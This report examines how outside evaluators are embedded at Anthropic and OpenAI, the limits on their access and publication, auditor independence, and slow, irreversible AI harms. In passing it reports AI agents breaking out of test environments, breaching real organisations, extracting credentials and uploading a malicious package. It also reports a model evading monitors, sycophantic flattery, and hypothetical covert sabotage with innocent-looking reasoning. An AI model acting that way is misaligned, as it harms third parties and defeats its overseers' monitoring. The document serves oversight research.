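After the attack, both companies pledged to let evaluators work inside them, but went about it in different ways. Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This programme is separate from the study of research speed, which began well before it.

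Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and publication rights depend on the tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations, those in the middle tier receive more information, and those in the top tier work much like employees. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, is to work on model evaluations and adversarial testing. In October, METR was the only evaluator with top-tier access.

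OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November and gave each a particular task. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The fourth assessor, the company Goodfire, specialises in interpreting models' internal computations.

| Assessor | Task | Time | Models and records within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and company practices | No end date reported | Internal systems generally, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
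| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | No length reported | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
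| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, supporting safety documents |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | No length reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, which OpenAI has not defined |

METR's role at Anthropic is the broadest of the five. METR can examine Anthropic's practices, whereas Mowshowitz notes that none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment at OpenAI was narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed. The two had also agreed in principle on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope. Goodfire's work is meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks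 more like technical help than an audit.

Access to staff also differs. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with other staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in the same report that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

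There is a case for OpenAI's approach. An assessor with a defined task can get exactly the data it needs and start at once, and OpenAI exposes fewer secrets. At OpenAI, METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI notes that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and it expects to deepen these relationships.

But an auditor with a fixed task cannot follow leads outside that task. The Hugging Face investigators knew that agents had also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, but they could not pursue this. Von Arx made a similar point about interviews, which help outsiders learn what they have missed. A list of approved staff is most likely to leave out the person whose concern the company doesn't know about or doesn't want to hear. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside safety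 collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they say to assessors.

Anthropic makes an exception for model architecture because, according to Clubic, it fears leaks from evaluators who may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details where they really matter. An auditor may therefore need Anthropic's permission to find out whether a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, even this arrangement falls short of the third assurance level, at which auditors may look into any system or decision.

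### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's work at OpenAI starts from four specific claims that evidence could refute. All concern subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. A team of six will assess the claims in two stages and publish one report on the claim about training incentives and another on the other three. The examples of contrary evidence here are illustrations and don't come from Apollo.

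| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive for subversion | A training task on which models scored higher when they secretly disabled a check |
| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion | A test in which a model quietly sabotages the work it was given |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | A log of an agent that hid its actions from OpenAI's staff |
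| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A model that sabotages a task while its written reasoning looks innocent |

This design gives Apollo the specific claims that outside auditors have usually lacked. To check the claim that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use", Apollo can ask which logs exist, search them, and build its own tests of the monitors meant to flag an attempt. One clear counterexample would refute the claim. If Apollo finds none, readers can judge the result by how thoroughly it searched and what it could not see.

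The claims also support one another. The second and third would be weak if the fourth were false, because evaluators and monitors might have missed subversion. The fourth is open to some doubt, since GPT-6 Astra could evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. The first claim helps because it doesn't depend on detecting subversion by the model. If training rewarded subversion, that is a warning even when every test is clean. Finding no such rewards is weaker evidence of safety, since a model may learn an unwanted goal that nobody can see in the reward signal.

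The result will also depend on definitions. The July agents misbehaved in an evaluation, so their conduct might not count as "internal use". It would be relevant to the second claim only if Apollo includes the models involved. A developer could keep a claim true by defining its terms narrowly. The four claims also leave out a lot, including theft of model weights, misuse by employees, what managers do with warnings, and whether OpenAI followed its own safety policy.

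### Can six people audit a frontier laboratory?

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of the METR team at Anthropic, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell replied that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He would still rather have the METR team than not, but he expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and some problems to go unreviewed.

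The Hugging Face investigation supports his point about the volume of material. Three people could not read a single week's records, and the AI agents that read for them made errors. More money would help only partly. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can presumably hire more people. But the work of its team at Anthropic is confidential, even from METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects.

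An auditor can check a random sample instead of reading everything. Six people could review 300 internal incident reports. If METR drew that many at random and found that Anthropic had handled all of them properly, it could conclude with 95% confidence, using the 3/n rule, that the share of mishandled reports was below about 1%. The method works for failures that are fairly common and leave a record. It would probably miss a single undisclosed training run or one warning that a manager ignored, and those may be the failures that matter most.

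A small team needs someone to tell it where to look for a rare failure. An engineer who mentions in casual conversation that a monitor has been off since March could save the team weeks of searching. Restrictions on staff contact therefore hinder a team of six more than a team of sixty, which could search more of the records itself. By that reasoning, Apollo's list of approved contacts may limit its work more than the size of its team does.

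Small teams have also produced useful results when the question was narrow. A team equivalent to two and a half people spent eleven weeks estimating how fast Anthropic was progressing, and disagreed with the company about a warning threshold. Another team of three people took six days to work out how hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack, after persuading OpenAI to hand over far more data than it first provided. Neither team claimed to have audited a whole company.

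Krell is right if "audit" means assurance that a laboratory has no serious undiscovered problem, because no team of six could give that assurance with any level of access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but do not replace them. That view obviously benefits developers, but it is hard to dispute at current staffing levels. Krell suggests that Anthropic embed more evaluators as its models become more capable, and that readers treat the findings until then as those of a pilot.

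## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the outside teams that now work inside them. The companies also decide what those teams can see and can remove some information from the reports, so the public can get a misleading picture even if every auditor is honest.

### Bias without lies

Suppose five competent teams would test the same model in different ways and honestly report failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If the developer picks the team with the mildest methods, the public reads 1%. The developer can identify that team without knowing the result in advance, because each team's earlier reports show how strict it tends to be.

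Payment can also bias an audit, because an auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to settle doubtful cases in the client's favour. METR and Transluce avoid this by taking no payment from the developers they assess. But they still need a developer's permission to study unreleased models, and a developer that dislikes a report can refuse permission next time.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in their report on the Hugging Face attack that their work might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this concern affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They still stood by their conclusions.

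A developer that controls publication can distort the record even more. If it commissions five audits and blocks the only damaging report, the public sees four accurate, clean reports. Smaller edits to a report are harder to judge. In June 2026, METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone after OpenAI reviewed its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, the Hugging Face investigators edited structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. Those edits may have made the report fairer, but nobody can check that without the earlier draft.

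### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on these pressures comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

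For one group of plants, the reform assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. A comparison group kept the usual system. Plants in the first group could no longer pick a lenient auditor or stop paying a strict one, and an auditor who invented a reading risked being caught.

Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although true emissions were typically higher. The reform made auditors more truthful and greatly reduced the share of plants they falsely reported as compliant. Plants with reformed audits also cut their pollution, probably because they could no longer count on a false report. This result matters most because the purpose of an audit is to change what a company does.

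The reform changed several things at once, so these results don't show how much each change contributed. For example, central payment might have achieved little if plants could still choose their auditors.

Frontier AI auditing has none of the three features in full. Developers select their auditors, and no central fund pays them. Nonprofit auditors that refuse fees avoid part of the payment problem but still rely on developers for computing power. Repeat checks are almost impossible when evidence stays confidential or disappears. For example, no second team could rerun the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

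METR and Transluce have public reputations to protect and publish the limits of their work, so it would be wrong to infer that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did. But AI auditors have more room for unconscious leniency, because nobody has an agreed way to measure how likely a model is to deceive its developer. By contrast, a second inspector can measure emissions from the same factory chimney and compare them with a legal limit.

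### What the contracts allow

METR and the Hugging Face investigators described the conditions of their own work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) did the same. Reuters reported the publication rights that come with Anthropic's three tiers.

| Engagement | Who pays | Who approves the auditor's staff | What the developer can cut or block | Can the auditor say that something is missing? |
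|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR on GPT-5.6 Sol** | METR's policy is to take no payment | Not reported | OpenAI had to approve the whole post | METR disclosed OpenAI's power to block; no right to flag a particular cut reported |
| **Hugging Face investigation** | No payment; OpenAI gave about $400,000 in computing credits | Not reported | Any non-public information | Yes, with a general statement on whether anything important was missing |
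| **Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio)** | Not reported | Not reported | Anthropic must approve publication | Not reported |
| **Anthropic, middle and top tiers (METR is in the top one)** | METR's policy is to take no payment | Not reported | Redactions, but no approval of the report | Yes, and it can dispute redactions publicly |
| **Apollo at OpenAI** | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power; no fee reported | Not reported | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including how the cuts affect its conclusions |
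| **Transluce at OpenAI** | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Yes, if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The terms improved during 2026. For the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. By November, Apollo and Transluce had agreements that let them tell readers when restrictions had weakened their conclusions.

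Such a notice helps readers decide how much to trust a finding, but it can't replace the missing evidence. The Hugging Face investigators gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty, and the investigators paraphrased others, marking each paraphrase. Readers can see where the original words are missing but can't check whether the paraphrases are fair.

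An auditor who has read the text a company removed from a public report can flag the omissions and also give the public at least one outside opinion informed by that text. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it saw the unredacted version and an unredacted draft of an internal review. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had a version of the February 2026 risk report that included five passages Anthropic had cut from the public one.

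UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because it looks bad. Apollo would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI was keeping that promise, because it cannot flag a document it does not know exists.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was off for a month. If the logs show this, Apollo can report it. If no logs survive, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI declines to give it, Apollo can tell readers only that it declined. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it gives OpenAI the most control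 over claims with the least written evidence.

The worst restriction on Transluce is that it can't publish results about internal-only models, and its pilot includes at least one. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model, so under the same rule the investigators could have published very little about the attack. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least question management about them. It will also publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it, which is useful because a pattern of refusals can be informative.

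OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but OpenAI could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI can approve individual team members in many of the four new assessments. Publishing the number of rejections, with the general reason for each, would make abuse easier to spot.

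The prospect of future work may also influence evaluators. Transluce and OpenAI had not settled the details of their planned 2027 assessment when Transluce announced the pilot. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freer publication rights after the current review. Starting with a small project is sensible when two organisations don't know each other, but it gives the evaluator more reason to soften its first report than any later one, because the first could shape the relationship.

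### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the companies' negotiations who said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish.

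The sources were anonymous, and both companies partly disputed the account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Neither reply rules out substantial control over some reports or parts of them. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

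One source said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October, and the terms it announced a week later give METR considerable freedom. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what they cover.

The companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors. This concern is real, and it is hard to resolve because a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a new training method makes models more capable but also rewards them for hiding errors, a report that omits the method leaves out the cause of the problem.

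One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. This might prevent leaks, but it would also show the company which tests were coming and discourage staff from speaking freely. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that had applied to whole organisations, METR could not have worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other teams could have taken its place.

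*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often give companies this time so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before the company fixes it. The argument is much weaker for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because attackers can't exploit that. A fixed deadline, with extensions only for findings that would help an attacker, would cover the cases where a delay is justified.

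The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired say the November terms make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They may hold a grudge, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, gave a firsthand account in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. He recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company, although its chief executive had already promised them access like an employee's.

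### Minimum conditions, and the Accenture test

Evaluators have tried to set terms of their own. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). By October it had over 200 signatures. They asked for at least five things:

- Evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
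- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company should have only a limited time to redact a report, and should do so only to protect critical interests such as privacy or security.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such a conflict.
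- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The signatories include people from METR, SecureBio and Transluce, who would benefit from better terms, though they signed in a personal capacity. Transluce's chief executive was among them, yet eight weeks later Transluce accepted much weaker terms from OpenAI. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It presumably judged that limited access was better than none, and OpenAI can expect other evaluators to decide the same.

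The first condition allows a developer to pay for an evaluation but rules out other significant business with the evaluator. Otherwise, the evaluator could disclose a fixed fee for the audit and still worry about losing a much larger contract.

Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty is a good test of this rule. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic had announced a multi-year commercial partnership with Accenture in December 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The two companies were forming a joint business group, and about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude models. Accenture therefore earns money from helping customers adopt the products that its subsidiary will evaluate.

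If "evaluation organisation" includes the parent company, this arrangement does not meet the Forum's first condition. Accenture owns Faculty and would bear some of the cost if a damaging report put customers off Claude. Counting only Faculty's own business would therefore miss the purpose of the rule, even if Faculty's work were kept separate from Accenture's sales. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. In October, Anthropic was still working out what its evaluators could access and how they would report.

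Faculty may still do good work, and Anthropic may learn a great deal from its tests, as companies do from consultants they pay. But the public should give more weight to a report from an organisation with no such business at stake.

Ownership could become a problem at OpenAI too. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

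### Remedies

Developers could pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to hire auditors. This would come closest to the Gujarat reform. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The fund could also buy computing power, so the Hugging Face investigators would not have had to rely on OpenAI's credits.

Paying auditors from the fund would not make them independent if developers could still choose them, because developers would choose the most lenient team. The body that runs the fund should therefore also assign the auditors. It could draw lots among the teams qualified for each subject, since a biosecurity group, for example, is not equipped to assess a training run. Developers would also have to accept the team they were assigned, which none has offered to do.

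Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with several grades and specialist qualifications. They also want standard contract terms, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Accreditation would keep out incompetent auditors and give the others a licence they could lose. Accreditation alone would do little about selection, since a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed team.

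Repeat checks require a body that oversees auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees financial auditors in the United States. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could give a second team the evidence from a sample of finished audits and compare the two teams' conclusions. Developers would have to preserve the models and transcripts until then. Of all the remedies, this one would do most to expose an auditor who had been lenient with a client, but it needs access that only a law or a very generous developer would provide.

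Government evaluators don't need a developer's fees or repeat business, but they do need its cooperation. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it took six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for the fix.

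Politics can also affect who leads government evaluators. Transformer relayed a report that the US Commerce Department had lined up a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then changed its mind while he was starting the job. A government evaluator is still a useful check on private ones, because it has different weaknesses and the developer can't replace it.

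Researchers who work without a developer's invitation avoid most of these pressures, because the company did not choose them, doesn't pay them and can't edit their reports. But it can close their accounts or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of use. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, legal protections for people who test systems in good faith. They would limit the protection to researchers who follow established good practice, so that an attacker could not claim to have been doing safety research.

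Protecting uninvited researchers is probably the cheapest remedy, and a developer could adopt part of it immediately by promising not to ban or sue them. It would help most with products that anyone can use. An uninvited researcher could have found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak after release, but could not have studied the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

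## Why some harms appear late and cannot be undone

Even an auditor with full access and complete freedom to publish can report only what is visible at the time of the audit. Some harms take months or years to appear, and by then the system may have many more users, or switching it off may no longer help.

### Five stages of delay

Five things have to happen between the cause of a harm and a response to it: the harm develops, someone notices it, someone links it to the AI system, the developer discloses what it knows, and someone acts. Sometimes a party other than the developer has to act, because the developer can withdraw its own model but can't fix a security flaw in someone else's website.

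*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk assessments and red-teaming often cannot anticipate harms that emerge over long periods, in particular settings, or through unpredictable interactions among people using AI tools.

Other harms produce no single event for a newspaper to report. Public incident databases rely largely on news reports. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), this makes them over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse harms.

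Even a visible harm may be hard to link to an AI system if it also has other causes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in 10,000 suffers a certain crisis each year, and that a chatbot with 800 million users raises this rate by 5%. About 80,000 users would have had the crisis anyway, and the chatbot adds 4,000. Nobody could tell which group a single case belonged to. Researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use the chatbot, but, as Mengesha and colleagues note, the usage data they need is rarely public.

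### Four cases by date

Two of the cases below come mainly from the developers' own accounts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives Anthropic's dates for three break-ins by its models. The Medicare case, in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

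| Stage | GPT-4o's sycophantic update | Chatbots and self-harm | Medicare statistics portal | Anthropic's test incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm develops** | From 24 April 2025 | Often over thousands of messages | 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) | From April 2026 |
| **Someone notices** | By 27 April | News reports of suicides, 2024–2026 | By 12 August, in a review at OpenAI | 23 July, from suspicious transcripts |
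| **Someone links it to the system** | By 27 April | Lawsuits allege a link | By 12 August | 24 July |
| **Developer discloses** | First details that week, full account on 2 May | OpenAI statement about its users, 2025 | 10 September, to the agency | 27 July to those affected, 30 July to the public |
| **Someone acts** | New instructions on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | Families sue; no single date | Agency starts repairs by 14 September | Anthropic halts the tests on 23 July |

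OpenAI took about three days to recognise the sycophancy problem in a new version of GPT-4o. Its tests had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The problem became obvious within a weekend, probably because the change was abrupt and users could compare the model with the one they had used days before. If the same change had come in small steps over a year, they would have had no clear earlier version to compare it with. The rollback also could not undo any decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

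Anthropic's incidents took much longer to come to light. Its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and the two that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had not noticed. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic did not learn until long afterwards, on 24 July, that its own test had produced it.

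Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The review missed a fourth, from January, because it left out a set of test sessions, according to Mint's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Anthropic found that incident in August, about seven months after it happened, and disclosed it on 9 September.

In the Medicare case, much of the delay came after OpenAI knew about the incident. It had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the security hole on 15 September. OpenAI's delay left the hole open longer than necessary.

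Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the late notice and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better.

The disclosure also left it unclear what had happened. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the later statement, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. The accounts appear to conflict, which matters because the agency would need to replace any leaked credentials.

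OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their old records only after the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's teams had seen signs of agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The delays in these cases were therefore partly due to the wait for another incident to prompt a search, and routine checks might have shortened them. The measured delays may also be misleadingly short, because they exclude harms that nobody has found yet.

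The start of the lag is hardest to identify in the self-harm cases. Mengesha and colleagues describe news reports about people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. Lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems. If the allegations are right, the cause was a long relationship with a chatbot, so no single message or day marks when the lag began.

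### How growth multiplies exposure

Exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as the opportunity for harm to occur, can grow a great deal during a long lag. If use doubles every *d* months and a harm takes *L* months to show, exposure will have grown in that time by a factor of

2^(L/d)

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, doubling about every eight months on average. If its early users suffered a harm that took two years to show, eight times as many people would be using the product when the first cases came to light. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users at the time of the failed update, close to the roughly 460 million that steady doubling would predict.

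Growth also means that most of the harm already caused is still hidden when the first cases appear. If use has been growing at a steady rate for a long time, total use to date has also grown by 2^(L/d) over the past *L* months. Only the use from before then has had time to produce visible harm, so the visible cases are a fraction 1/2^(L/d) of those already caused. With doubling every eight months, this gives:

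| Time for the harm to show | Growth in exposure | Hidden cases for every 100 visible ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.01 times | 1 |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 30 |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 180 |
| 2 years | 8 times | 700 |
| 3 years | 23 times | 2,200 |

An investigator who found 100 cases of a harm that takes two years to appear should therefore expect about 700 more, even if the developer withdrew the system that day. Early treatment might prevent some of those cases if someone could identify the people at risk.

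These figures assume that every use carries the same risk and that every case takes the same time to appear. Growth also has a limit, since another eightfold increase from 800 million would be 6.4 billion people. But a risky kind of use can grow faster than the number of users. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

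A large user base helps people discover failures that appear quickly, even rare ones. But growth is much more dangerous when a harm is slow to appear, because the extra users increase the number of people affected without leading to much earlier discovery.

A rising number of reports is hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number can rise because people report more, more people use the system, or each use has become more harmful. They looked for conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged either or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 it had twelve, which an automated analysis estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 instances.

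Only six of the twelve were about individual cases; three described safety tests, and three were composite reports, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about its own users. Most of the jump presumably came from these broader sources, so it isn't evidence that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous in a year. But the figure of two is also a very poor estimate of what happened in 2024.

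### What makes a harm hard to reverse

Delay matters more because withdrawing a system may not end the harm or repair the damage. OpenAI could replace the faulty GPT-4o in about 24 hours because it controlled the service people were using. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this, because anyone with a copy can keep running it, fine-tune away its safeguards and pass it on, as happened when LLaMA's weights were shared on BitTorrent. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the people most likely to misuse the model have no reason to switch. The added danger may still shrink as defences improve and attackers gain access to better models anyway.

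Copied data raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but it can't change a customer's medical history or date of birth. A cooperative developer can delete its copy of the data, but if a criminal had it, nobody could be sure that every copy was gone. Copies can also spread quickly. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package that Mythos 5 uploaded during the hour before its removal.

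Once people depend on an AI system, withdrawing it can itself cause harm. Rowe and colleagues collected 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026 and found growing grief over AI companions that companies had discontinued. This is decent evidence that the problem exists but weak evidence of how common it is, because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The researchers also checked a sample of the selected posts by hand and found that about three in ten were not about AI harms.

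Suppose a company learns after two years that its companion app makes lonely people lonelier. Neither closing the app nor phasing it out would return users to how they were before they started using it. Closing it at once would stop the original harm but take away what some users now rely on most, while giving notice and phasing it out slowly would let that harm continue for longer.

People may also lose skills when they hand work over to AI. One person can often relearn a skill with practice, but an organisation may not recover so easily. If a company spends ten years giving AI the tasks on which beginners used to learn, it will have few employees with ten years' experience, and it won't be able to produce them quickly however much it spends. Losing some skills matters little, but losing the skills people need to notice an AI system's mistakes is worrying because it would lengthen the detection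 lag for every other harm.

Flaws can also pass from one model to the next. OpenAI describes training its models on ideal responses written by "humans or existing models", so a flaw in an existing model could end up in its successor's training data. The GPT-4o update also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward signal. OpenAI thinks these ratings probably amplified the sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

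If a developer withdraws a model but keeps the data it produced, the flaw may return in models trained on that data. The developer can filter the data or train against a flaw it knows about, but it can't do this for a hidden objective that nobody has found. When OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025, it had a recent, acceptable version to return to. But if a company discovers a flaw in all of its last four models, the most recent version without the flaw may be too outdated for customers to accept.

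### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a new technology fairly easily but don't yet know which changes it needs. By the time its harms are clear, they have built jobs, habits and other technology around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

The GPT-4o update shows that the dilemma doesn't always arise. OpenAI learned what was wrong within days, while it could still easily reverse the change. The dilemma arises when people come to depend on a technology faster than they learn about its harms, which is much more likely when a harm takes two years to appear than when it takes a few days.

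Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people can easily discover and correct, rather than relying on better forecasts, which he did not think would solve this problem. A developer that followed this advice would keep older model versions ready for use, preserve records, and avoid making a critical service depend on a system that has no substitute. It would also be much more cautious about publishing a model's weights than about offering the same model through its own servers.

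### The option value of waiting

Economists can put a value on keeping a choice open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knew how valuable it would be if preserved. Preserving the area leaves the option of developing it later, but development can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher showed that the chance to learn more gives waiting an extra benefit, called option value, even for a decision-maker who isn't risk-averse.

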